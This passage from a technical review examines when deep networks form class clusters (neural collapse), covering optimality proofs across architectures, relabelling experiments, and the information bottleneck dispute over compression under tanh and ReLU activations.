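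For ten classes, the construction assigns each class one of the ten possible pairs of five directions, so the intermediate layers need only five dimensions instead of ten. Two classes that share a direction are 60 degrees apart, and two that share none are perpendicular. In the last hidden layer, each neuron has weight −1 on one pair of directions and +1 on the other three. Up to a common scale, its input to the ReLU is −2 for the class with that pair, 0 for classes that share one direction with it and +2 for classes that share none. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which brings the number of independent directions back to ten, enough for the final layer to fit the one-hot labels.

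Using fewer dimensions lowers the penalty. In a chain of linear layers, the minimum penalty for producing a matrix through L factors grows with the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Ten singular values of 1 and five of √2 have the same total squared size, but with two factors these sums are 10 and 7.1. With four factors they are 10 and 5.9, and in the limit of many factors they approach 10 and 5. The penalty in a deep network therefore depends mainly on how many directions the network uses.

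The low-rank solution arranges the classes differently but keeps the clusters. The 2024 paper also proves that at every optimum of the deep model, each class is a single point in the last hidden layer. Every experiment in the paper ended with this kind of collapse.

Low-rank solutions also appeared in trained networks, but under heavy regularisation. A ResNet20 with five extra layers, trained with the ordinary form of weight decay, used 8 or 9 dimensions in the third extra layer on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, whereas collapse with perpendicular means would use 10. The weight decay coefficients were 0.08 and 0.04, compared with 0.0005 or less in the 2020 experiments, though the setups differ too much for an exact comparison. In the deep model itself, weaker penalties and wider layers often led gradient descent to the perpendicular arrangement, even though it was not optimal. Networks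 may therefore collapse in this way because of the path that training takes.

### Linear layers at the end

Jacot and colleagues' proof for wide networks (ICLR 2025) drops the assumption of free features. It uses squared loss, one-hot labels and ordinary weight decay on all the weights. Besides the conditions on width and initial weights, the theorem about training requires a small penalty and enough small steps. The slope of the activation function must stay between some positive number and 1. This excludes ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs, and tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes approach zero. A smoothed ReLU with a small slope on the negative side qualifies. Jacot and colleagues expect a similar result for ReLU but do not prove it.

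Even spacing needs more assumptions than the merging of each class. Jacot and colleagues prove it at global minima of the penalised loss if the non-linear layers can output the labels exactly, and they also give a condition based on stability at large learning rates. In both cases, spacing gets more even as the network gains linear layers at the end, because balanced layers share equally any unevenness in the map they compute together. If that map stretches one direction 16 times as much as another, the ratio is 4 in each of two layers, or about 1.4 in each of eight. In ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, adding linear layers made the spacing more even in the last layer, as predicted, but had little effect on the spread within classes.

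This result differs from the low-rank result, in which extra layers made the spacing worse, because no ReLU follows these linear layers. Squared loss with one-hot labels needs K independent directions in the output, and a linear layer cannot restore a direction that an earlier layer has dropped. The pairs construction works only because a later ReLU restores the missing directions.

### Residual connections

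In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged. This changes what the norm penalty favours. Suppose a one-dimensional network with ten layers has to double its input. Without residual connections, each layer must multiply its input by about 1.07, and the squared weights add up to 11.5. With them, each block only has to add about 7 per cent, and the squared weights add up to 0.05. As depth increases, the total rises without residual connections and falls with them, reaching 101 and 0.005 respectively at 100 layers.

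In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) used this effect to prove that collapse is approximately optimal in both architectures, with actual inputs instead of free features. A transformer adds attention layers, which let each position in a text or image draw on others. The theorem covers networks with LayerNorm and one linear layer per block, under cross-entropy or squared loss with balanced one-hot labels. It assumes a constant penalty on all weights except the biases and the input layer. Hidden vectors must have at least 4 dimensions in a ResNet and at least 2V + 2 in a transformer with V distinct tokens. The inputs to a ResNet must all be different, and identical contexts in a transformer must have the same label, a condition that ordinary next-word training does not meet. As the number of blocks L grows,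 the distance of every global optimum from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L.

Blocks often contain two linear layers instead of one, and the result then requires a weaker penalty. For ten such blocks to double a number, the product of each block's two weights must be about 0.07, so each weight is about 0.27. The sum of the squared weights then no longer becomes negligible as depth grows. The theorem for such blocks keeps the last layer's penalty constant and requires the penalty on the other weights to shrink faster than 1/log L. The 2025 paper gives a dataset on which a constant penalty prevents full collapse.

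The proof builds a network that moves training examples into place one at a time, so it doesn't describe how training would lead to collapse. But when networks of 2 to 34 blocks were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, the deeper ones came closer to collapse. For the film reviews, the paper reports only the runs that converged.

### Depth without a penalty

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues found that the low-rank effect in deep linear networks does not need a penalty either. With cross-entropy, gradient flow in these networks tends towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for a large margin at a given total norm. They proved that, with balanced classes and layers at least as wide as the number of classes K, even spacing is not the best such solution if L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or if L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4. Even spacing is still a local optimum, so training can end there.

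In the limit of infinite depth, placing the K classes at equal intervals around a circle is provably optimal among solutions in which each class is a single point, all features have equal length and the matrix of scores is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. This circle is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margins when the features have too few dimensions for a simplex. Depth therefore has a similar effect to a narrow layer, even when every layer is wide.

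To compare the margins for ten classes, we scale every matrix to norm 1. With one weight matrix, the smallest margin is 0.111 for the simplex and 0.019 for the circle. With four, it is 0.0041 for the simplex and 0.0068 for the circle. The circle does better with four, even though its neighbours are only 36 degrees apart, because a signal confined to two directions loses less strength with each multiplication than one spread over nine. Cross-entropy allows the circle because it only requires the correct score to be the highest, whereas squared loss would require all ten directions to match the labels.

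Garrod and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why earlier experiments rarely found low-rank solutions. Most of the 2020 networks had shortcuts, but VGG did not, and it showed the weakest collapse. This fits the theorem about residual networks, though VGG differs from the other two architectures in other ways too.

### One task with several optima

If these theorems hold as stated, the optimal representation for a task depends on the architecture. The table shows the optimal representation in each setting for one task, classifying inputs into ten balanced classes with one-hot labels.

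| Architecture | Loss and penalty | One point per class | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free features, one linear layer | Cross-entropy or squared loss, with a penalty | Optimal | Optimal |
| Free features, three or more layers with ReLU between them | Squared loss, with a penalty | Optimal in the last hidden layer | Not optimal |
| Free features, two or more linear layers | Cross-entropy, largest margin for a given norm | Optimal | Not optimal |
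| ResNet or transformer with one linear layer per block, in the limit of many blocks | Cross-entropy or squared loss, with a penalty | Optimal | Optimal |

The third row's result for single points follows from the merging argument, because averaging a class's vectors preserves the margins and reduces the norm.

The task alone therefore does not require a particular spacing of the classes. The spacing changes with depth, residual connections and the loss, even when the images and labels stay the same. The merging of each class to a point is more robust, but it also depends on the architecture. In the small ReLU network with four inputs, where the features were not free, a penalty on the weights kept inputs of the same class apart. Any claim that a task requires clusters therefore has to specify the architecture, the loss and the penalty. None of these comparisons replaces an elementwise activation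 function with one that treats all directions alike, so they do not show how much this difference in symmetry contributes.

### Do one-hot labels contribute?

One-hot labels are also a design choice. Every pair of them is the same distance apart, so swapping the names of two classes leaves the geometry of the labels unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. The simplex has the same symmetry, and for three classes the centred one-hot labels are also three vectors at 120 degrees. Neural collapse may therefore partly copy the label code.

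Under squared loss, the theory supports the conjecture. Jacot and colleagues show that last-layer features can become approximately a rotated and rescaled copy of the label matrix. In the unconstrained features model, the labels also determine the features when the code is not one-hot. Researchers could test the resulting predictions by training networks with other codes.

If the targets for the three classes are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, the model predicts three points on a line, with the middle class at the origin. Each class still forms a cluster, but the 120-degree angles disappear. If two balanced classes have label vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 between them, the model predicts features with a cosine of about 0.5 when the penalty is weak. If every picture has its own slightly different target, each cluster should spread out. In the model, discrete labels therefore create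 the clusters, and the distances between labels determine how the clusters are arranged.

A different test would be to rotate the one-hot labels, which would move them off the output axes but keep the distances between them. With squared loss and a linear final layer, rotating W to match leaves the loss and the penalty unchanged, so the optimal features stay the same. If a trained network's features did change shape, the cause would have to be something that depends on the choice of output axes, such as an optimiser that rescales each weight separately.

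Cross-entropy is harder to use for these tests because softmax has its own permutation symmetry. Reordering the scores reorders the probabilities in the same way. Changing the label code would therefore leave one source of the symmetry in place, whereas with squared loss researchers can change the code alone.

However, the classes can be arranged less symmetrically than their labels. One-hot labels treat all pairs of classes alike, but on a circle of ten classes, some pairs are 36 degrees apart and others are 180. The pairs construction also places some classes closer together than others. So even if one-hot labels contribute to neural collapse, the architecture still affects whether the best representation keeps the labels' symmetry.

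## Whether trained clusters follow the labels or the data

The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs, so it predicts that clusters depend on the labels alone. Researchers can test this by changing the labels while keeping the architecture and photographs the same. If the prediction is right, the clusters should regroup to match the new labels.

### Relabelled photographs

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) relabelled the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in two ways. First, they merged the classes in pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cars with frogs, to make five labels. Separately, they split each original class at random into two, to make twenty labels. They trained ResNet-18 on both versions with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

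They then measured the average squared distance between last-layer representations, within each original class and between every two original classes. If only the merged labels mattered, aeroplanes would be as close to dogs as to each other. If only the pictures mattered, aeroplanes and dogs would be as far apart as any other two classes.

The result lay between these extremes and changed during training. With five labels, the representations first formed ten groups, one for each original class. After the network had fitted the training set, classes with the same label moved together, and the usual measures showed neural collapse. But even at the end, aeroplanes were closer to other aeroplanes than to dogs. With twenty labels, the network again started with ten groups. It separated the random halves later, which it could do only by memorising individual pictures, since nothing in a picture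 shows which half it belongs to. At the end, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

Such structure can remain even when the variance ratio is low. Suppose four original classes sit at −10.1, −9.9, 9.9 and 10.1, and the two negative classes share one label while the two positive classes share another. The variance within labels is 0.01 and the variance between them is 100, so the ratio is 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse. But a threshold at 10 still separates the two positive classes.

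Yang and colleagues tested how much of the original grouping survived by trying to recover the ten classes from the five-label network. They took the training representations for each label, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE (a method that keeps near neighbours close together) and split them into two clusters. For this they needed to know only that each label covered two classes. They then trained a linear classifier on the full representations, using the ten recovered clusters as labels. It classified over 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on the ten true labels. If each pair of classes had collapsed completely, no classifier could have exceeded 50 per cent.

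This accuracy shows that the information remained, but not that the gaps were large, because a linear classifier can use a difference of any size. However, the gaps were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

### Similar inputs merge more easily

The merged pairs in this experiment had little in common. Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using as labels its 20 official superclasses, which group similar things. This time some of the original classes mixed. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. When they merged the classes at random instead, the network separated the original classes much better.

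The small ReLU network with four inputs behaved similarly. Its optimal solution merged inputs with the same label only if they pointed in similar directions. One set of features may be enough to detect both bicycles and motorcycles, while aeroplanes and dogs probably need different ones. If so, the task still partly explains the surviving structure, provided "task" includes the inputs as well as the labels.

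Yang and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer and fixed readout weights. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters with perpendicular means, and each label covers two clusters. They proved that after a limited number of gradient steps, the hidden vectors of two inputs from the same cluster are much closer together than those of two inputs from different clusters with the same label.

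The separation starts from the random initial weights. The activation function is z³/3 near zero, so its slope is z², and a neuron learns faster from inputs to which it already responds strongly. If a neuron's initial response to one of the two clusters labelled +1 is positive, it grows at an increasing rate, whereas a negative response shrinks towards zero. Roughly a quarter of the neurons start out positive for the first cluster and negative for the second, and these come to respond mainly to the first. With a linear activation function, each update would raise a neuron's response to both clusters about equally, so training would not separate the two responses. The theorem therefore depends on the activation function as well as the data. It also requires far more input dimensions than examples. Yang and colleagues' sample setting would pair a million dimensions with about 83 examples.

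The architecture matters in the photograph experiments too. DenseNet and ResNet kept the original classes apart within the merged labels, but VGG's representations showed only the five label clusters, even early in training. The images and labels were the same, so the difference must come from the network or the way it trains. Yang and colleagues do not know the cause. The activation function is unlikely to explain it, since all three architectures normally use ReLU.

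### Words that play the same role

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether two classes merge because they look alike or because they play the same role in the task. The artificial sentences of Laurent and colleagues avoid this problem because each word enters the network as a one-hot vector, and all one-hot vectors are equally far apart.

The task is to sort sentences into 1,000 categories. Each category is a fixed sequence of 15 concepts, such as one that begins dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable, and each sentence replaces each concept with a random word for it. The labels identify the category but not the concepts. The network gives each word a vector of 100 numbers, joins the 15 vectors end to end and applies a linear layer.

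When all words were equally common, the network classified every test sentence correctly after training on five sentences per category. The words collapsed to three points, which formed an equilateral triangle. Similarity between inputs cannot explain these clusters, and the network has no activation function that could. The experiment is therefore some of the clearest evidence that a task can produce clusters. The clustering is still not fit-required, because slightly different vectors for "butter" and "cheese" could also give the right answers.

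Laurent and colleagues proved that the triangle minimises the loss plus weight decay when words are equally common, training sentences are unlimited and no category is special. The theorem predicts vectors of length 1.422. In the experiment with five sentences per category, the average length was 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

For the rays that form when word frequencies differ, Laurent and colleagues also worked out how length depends on frequency. The gradient is zero only if the length r of a word's vector satisfies

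(λ/L)(r/c)(m − 1 + e^(mcr/(m−1))) = μ,

where μ is the word's frequency within its concept, m the number of concepts, L the sentence length, λ the weight decay and c the length of the readout vectors. For very short vectors, length is roughly proportional to frequency, and for long ones it grows only logarithmically. They expect these solutions to be optimal but have not proved it.

With LayerNorm, one point per concept is provably optimal, whatever the word frequencies. With unequal frequencies and five sentences per category, the network classified 45 per cent of test sentences correctly without LayerNorm and 100 per cent with it. In such a small sample, one vegetable position may contain mostly common words and another mostly rare ones. The readout weights for the two positions then differ in size, although both should detect vegetables. With 500 sentences per category, these differences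 averaged out and both networks reached 100 per cent.

Laurent and colleagues suggest that image networks should likewise give two patches of grass the same representation, but their experiments and proofs cover only words.

### Unseen images

Most studies of neural collapse measure it on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines two versions for new images. In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point of its most probable class. In weak test collapse, it lands on one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one. Both definitions must hold for a training set of any size, as training continues indefinitely.

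Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because a network trained on ten images would have to provide the best possible classifier. Exact weak test collapse is possible only if the data has gaps. A network computes a continuous function, so if the possible images include a gradual transition from a cat to a dog, their representations must also pass through the space between the cat's point and the dog's. Training images can collapse even if the data has no gaps, because there are finitely many of them. Complete collapse on the training set therefore does not make a representation quantised.

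In experiments with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets, the variance ratio often became negligible for training images but never for test images. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images became more clustered and the training images less clustered. They stopped each run at a fixed training loss and expect the training images to collapse eventually at any dataset size.

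*On the role of neural collapse in transfer learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) had earlier found that collapse extends to new samples. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Hui and colleagues count only collapse that occurs with a training set of fixed size.

Hui and colleagues also found that collapse can accompany less useful representations. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish animals from objects, saved it at several stages, and retrained each copy to recognise eight of the original classes. Copies with more collapse reached lower accuracy. But the copies also differed in how long they had trained before being saved, so collapse may not have caused the lower accuracy.

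This seems to conflict with the 93 per cent recovery from merged labels. One possible reason is that "animals" groups similar classes, which merge more easily than dissimilar classes such as aeroplanes and dogs.

### Continuous targets

In regression, a network predicts numbers instead of classes, so the targets can be continuous. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots, the speed and steering of a simulated car, and people's ages from photographs. The last-layer representations collapsed to a space with as many dimensions as the target, rather than to points. This space was a line for age and a plane for speed and steering.

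The unconstrained features model predicts that features vary as continuously as the target. For a single target y with squared loss and a weak enough penalty, the optimal features are h = a(y − ȳ)e, where ȳ is the average target, e is any unit vector and a is a constant. If the target is age and the average is 40, people aged 30 and 50 lie on opposite sides of the origin, and a person aged 31 lies close to the one aged 30. As in classification, the penalty removes variation in directions that the readout ignores.

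This supports the earlier conjecture that discrete labels create the clusters in classifiers. The robot networks used ReLU and weight decay, so this combination does not by itself reduce representations to a few points. However, the paper's tests measure only whether representations lie in the right subspace, so they would not detect small clumps along the line.

Andriopoulos and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, but a very small amount was enough to produce it. With squared loss, only weight decay removes variation in the ignored directions, whereas cross-entropy can favour collapse even without weight decay.

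### When clusters track the labels

Label clusters develop late in training, so a short run can leave the data's own groups dominant. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one pass through a very large dataset do not collapse on their training data, because they never fit it. They add that these networks can still perform as well as ones that collapse. Collapse also varied by layer in a small network trained on MNIST, where the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least.

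The effect of weight decay is less clear in classification than in regression. Yang and colleagues found that some combinations of learning rate and weight decay preserved more of the original structure in CIFAR-10 than others. Separately, they trained a small network on eight Gaussian clusters with merged labels, and weight decay made no difference to how well the clusters stayed apart. Weight decay acts slowly, though, and those runs may have been too short, at 1,000 steps, for it to matter.

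If a layer is too narrow for the number of classes, the classes cannot be evenly spaced, but extra width does not make inputs with the same label merge. In the Gaussian experiment, wider hidden layers kept the original clusters further apart relative to the spread within each cluster.

Hong and Ling derive exactly when the inputs allow a collapsed optimum in two-layer ReLU networks without biases, under a penalty on the hidden vectors and readout. In such an optimum, the hidden vectors of different classes are perpendicular, so each active neuron responds to only one class. For every class there must therefore be a weight vector β with β·x = 1 for all inputs x in that class and β·x ≤ 0 for all others.

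Whether such a β exists depends largely on how the number of input dimensions, d, compares with the number of examples per class, n. If all the inputs are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least the total number of examples, β can produce any pattern of responses, so collapse is possible under any labelling, even a random one. If d is less than n, the equations outnumber the unknowns and generally have no solution.

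For example, CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per picture and 5,000 training pictures per class, so a two-layer network of this kind could not be expected to collapse, however wide it was. It could collapse with 300 linearly independent pictures per class, even with shuffled labels.

Between these limits, clusters in the data favour collapse. For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and noise σ in each coordinate, collapse is optimal with high probability if σ/|μ| is below a constant times √((d − n)/(d log n)), provided d exceeds n by enough. Tight, well-separated classes meet this condition more easily. With K Gaussian classes, slightly more than n(K + 1)/2 dimensions are enough for collapse at any noise level. But a classifier that collapses on noisy data can still predict poorly. Hong and Ling prove a lower bound on the test error of every collapsed two-neuron classifier when the dimension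 is high and the noise is strong.

Deeper networks need a weaker condition on the data. In a three-layer network, a wide enough first layer is sufficient because, even with random weights, it maps the inputs to linearly independent vectors as long as no two inputs are parallel. But this result concerns the solution that minimises the training objective, and the ResNet-18 trained on merged labels still had separate representations for aeroplanes and dogs after 1,000 passes through the data.

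## Saturating activation functions and the dispute over compression

An activation function can create clusters from inputs that have neither gaps nor labels. The simplest mechanism is saturation. Tanh flattens out near −1 and 1, so large positive inputs all give nearly the same output, as do large negative ones. Suppose a tanh neuron without a bias receives the inputs 0.5, 1 and 2. Its outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96 with a weight of 1, but 0.987, 0.9999 and 1.0000 with a weight of 5.

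The inputs −0.5, −1 and −2 give the negatives of the outputs for 0.5, 1 and 2, so a weight of 5 turns six scattered numbers into two tight groups. If we treat the positive and negative numbers as two clusters, the ratio of within-cluster to between-cluster variance is 0.29 for the inputs, 0.08 after tanh with a weight of 1, and 0.00004 after tanh with a weight of 5. Multiplying by the weight does not change this ratio, so the values that enter tanh (±2.5, ±5 and ±10) are no more clustered than the inputs.

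When the neurons in a layer saturate, the representations gather near the corners of a hypercube, which is where clusters can form. The weights determine which inputs share a corner, because two inputs do so only if each neuron's activation has the same sign for both.

Training tends to push tanh networks towards saturation. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues, 2018) points out that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network that starts with small weights can compute only a nearly linear function until its weights grow. The paper responds to a theory that attributed the same clusters to the task and to noise in training, and described them as a loss of information.

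### Counting distinctions in bits

The mutual information between an input X and its representation T measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. It is defined as

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂[p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))] = H(T) − H(T|X).

Here H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) is the entropy of T, our uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. If four equally likely inputs have four different representations, I(X;T) is 2 bits. If the network instead gives them only two representations, each shared by two inputs, I(X;T) falls to 1 bit.

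The information bottleneck theory holds that a good representation T of an input X discards whatever does not help predict the label Y, so the task determines which distinctions between inputs are lost. Such a representation minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label relative to information about the input. A fall in I(X;T) during training is called compression.

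Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the theory on small tanh networks whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. They trained the networks from 50 random starting points without weight decay. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 zeros and ones, each with one of two labels.

To estimate I(X;T), they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with its bin number. T was then a list of bin numbers, and they could count how often each list occurred. Because the input determines the list, H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T).

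If we apply the same bins to the neuron above with a weight of 1, its outputs for inputs of 0.5, 1 and 2 fall into three different bins. If the inputs are equally likely, the estimate is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With a weight of 5, all three outputs fall into the top bin and the estimate is zero.

In the experiments, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Once the training error is small, the gradients from different batches largely cancel out, and the weights drift at random. They argued that this drift erases irrelevant detail and largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. They expected the same two phases in other networks and tasks.

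Compression did not always help, even in these experiments. In networks trained on only 5 per cent of the inputs, it also removed information about the label.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU in every layer except the last. ReLU has no upper limit, so they divided the range of activity during training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator that adds Gaussian noise to the activity instead of binning it. On the original task, softsign, which saturates more gently than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none.

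The difference can be explained using a model with a single hidden neuron, a standard Gaussian input and a growing weight. With tanh and 30 bins, 9 per cent of the outputs fall in the two end bins at a weight of 1, 74 per cent at 5 and 97 per cent at 50. The estimate first rises, as the outputs spread over more bins, and then falls towards 1 bit, which records only the sign of the input. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows. The model has no labels, so the compression here comes only from the activation function and the weight.

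Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They removed the randomness by computing gradients from the whole training set. The tanh networks still compressed and the ReLU networks still did not. The gradients of ReLU networks also went through the transition that was supposed to start compression, but no compression followed. So the randomness is not necessary for compression, and the transition is not sufficient for it.

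Compression was also not a reliable sign of generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data overfitted while they compressed, and the ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. Linear networks did not compress either, and some generalised well while others overfitted badly.

However, one experiment showed that the task can cause a network to discard irrelevant information even while its total information about the inputs rises. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. Information about the other 70 rose at first, then fell while the network was learning the relevant inputs, rather than in a separate later phase.

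### Why the true value cannot fall

In a tanh network without noise, the true mutual information doesn't fall during training, even if the binned estimate does. Suppose X can be any number between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes T = tanh(5X). Each further decimal place of T gives more information about X, without limit, so I(X;T) is infinite. With finitely many possible inputs, a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh gives each input its own representation for almost any choice of weights. The original experiment had 4,096 possible inputs, so I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training.

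The saturated neuron's outputs for 0.5, 1 and 2 are very close together, but they still differ, and inverting tanh recovers the inputs. With 40,000 equal bins instead of 30, the estimated mutual information is 1.58 bits again. Invertible transformations of T do not change mutual information, and moving points closer together without merging them is invertible. Exact mutual information therefore cannot be used to detect clusters of this kind.

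Saxe and colleagues showed that the measured compression depends on how the bins are chosen. When they spaced the bins evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, most layers of the tanh network no longer showed compression. When they used full floating-point precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. It fell only in the last and smallest tanh layers, near the end of training, when the outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different values to the same number.

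### Compression as clustering

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) made the mutual information between inputs and hidden representations meaningful by adding a small amount of independent Gaussian noise to each hidden neuron's output, during both training and measurement. Each input then produces a small cloud of representations instead of a point, and two inputs are hard to tell apart when their clouds overlap. The mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable.

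A network trained on MNIST made about 50 errors on the validation images with or without noise of standard deviation 0.05. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so rotating a layer's noise-free outputs doesn't change how much the clouds of noise around them overlap. The measure therefore detects clustering but not axis alignment, whereas rotation can change the result of binning each neuron's outputs.

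Goldfeld and colleagues first trained one noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. As the weight grew, the four outputs moved apart and carried more information about the input. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then approached the lower limit of tanh one after another, and the information fell each time two clusters of noisy outputs merged. If the four inputs are equally likely, complete merging of these three outputs would reduce the information from 2 bits to 0.81.

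They then added noise to the network from the original dispute. In the tanh version, the information in the three-neuron fifth layer rose until pass 28 and started falling around pass 80, when inputs with the same label began to cluster. Saturation later pushed the two classes to opposite corners of the cube, and the information fell further. This version classified 97 per cent of the test inputs correctly.

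Another version kept tanh and the task but pulled every weight matrix towards having perpendicular rows of length 1, which stops the weights from growing. Most neurons no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed, and compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98 per cent. Therefore, neither the task nor tanh requires tight clusters, even when the two are combined. The clusters in the first version also depended on the growth of the weights.

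Clustering can also occur without saturation. A linear version of the network compressed because it mapped the inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed several clusters. However, its test accuracy was only 89 per cent, so the two networks did not perform equally well. Inputs with the same label also moved together in a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which does not saturate because it has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues chose the starting weights to make the effect easy to see, so the example shows that such clustering is possible but not how common it is.

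With ordinary ReLU, some inputs gathered at zero while others kept moving further out along the positive axes. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the information stayed almost constant.

Goldfeld and colleagues then returned to networks without noise and found that binned entropy tracked the degree of clustering. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real change, but in the geometry of the representations. Binned entropy tracks clustering only in narrow layers, however. In the MNIST network, which also used tanh, the team gave each neuron two bins, one for negative and one for positive outputs. Nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern of bins, in every layer and throughout training, even though distances between the images' representations showed that the later layers had grouped them by class. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*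 (2019) likewise reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh, but in wide layers this does not rule out clustering.

### Compression without saturation

The ReLU result has another weakness, because an estimate made with fixed bins depends on how large the activities are as well as how clustered they are. Suppose four inputs produce activities of 0.2, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.4. With bins of width 1, they occupy two bins and the estimate is 1 bit. If the weights grow until the activities are 2, 4, 22 and 24, they occupy four bins and the estimate is 2 bits, although the variance ratio is the same. Tanh limits how far activities can spread, but ReLU does not, so growing weights can hide clustering in a ReLU network.

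In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell found that the highest activities in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. They therefore adjusted the bins for each layer and stage so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activity values. They trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on the original task, from 50 starting points for each activation function.

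On average, tanh compressed most, but ELU, Swish and a version of softplus shifted to pass through zero also compressed, although none of them saturates on both sides. Depending on their starting weights, ReLU networks compressed, gained information or hardly changed, so their average was nearly flat. Saturation on both sides is therefore not necessary for compression by this measure.

These bins have a drawback too, because they ignore the gaps between a single neuron's values, and those gaps are what make a representation clustered. If a neuron has four distinct values and there are four bins, each value falls into its own bin, whether the values are evenly spaced or form two tight pairs. Chelombiev and colleagues also used a method that scales added noise to the highest activity in the layer, and it gave similar results for the ReLU network they show. They acknowledge that neither method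 is rigorously derived and that their networks were small.

Adding a penalty on the squared weights made the ReLU networks compress strongly. Restricting the weights of a tanh network had the opposite effect in the experiments by Goldfeld and colleagues. The two restrictions differ, but the results suggest two separate mechanisms. Large weights produce clusters in tanh networks through saturation, while a penalty on weights can produce them by removing variation that later layers do not use.

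Only compression in the output layer correlated with accuracy. That layer used softmax in every network, so its compression cannot explain differences between the hidden activation functions.

### Later measurements

Another way to avoid infinite information is to give neurons a finite set of possible outputs. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, did this by rounding the activities. They found compression only in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in no hidden layer with ReLU. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, argue that such estimates can still be unreliable because there are too many possible patterns for a dataset to cover. Eight neurons with 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹. When every example has its own pattern, the estimate equals the logarithm of the number of examples, whatever the true value is.

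Nothnagel and Geiger therefore used neurons that output only 0 or 1, and measured mainly layers narrow enough for reliable estimates, which means about ten neurons at most with 10,000 test images. They trained 375 networks on the original task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the information at the end of training was at least 25 per cent below its highest value. This measure doesn't require the fall to happen in a separate late phase, and in one CIFAR-10 network it happened early in training.

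The MNIST results help to separate the effect of the activation function from that of the task. In these networks, every representation is at a corner of a cube from the first training step, because each neuron can output only two values. A layer of ten neurons has 1,024 corners and can carry up to 10 bits. In one network with 96.8 per cent test accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger interpret this as a collapse to about ten patterns, one for each digit. If so, the activation function made the representations discrete, while training on the labels reduced the number of corners in use.

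Compression was still not a reliable sign of generalisation. On MNIST, the correlation between accuracy and the information a layer retained ranged from −0.76 to 0.78, depending on the architecture. A representation can lose information because the network has discarded irrelevant details or because it has failed to learn relevant ones.

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) repeated the original experiment with five activation functions. With the standard binned measure, only tanh networks showed compression. They then defined a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide together but not separately. This measure fell during training with all five functions. However, it describes how the inputs combine to produce correct outputs, and it gives one result for the whole network instead of one per layer, so it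 doesn't show that the hidden representations of ReLU networks clustered.

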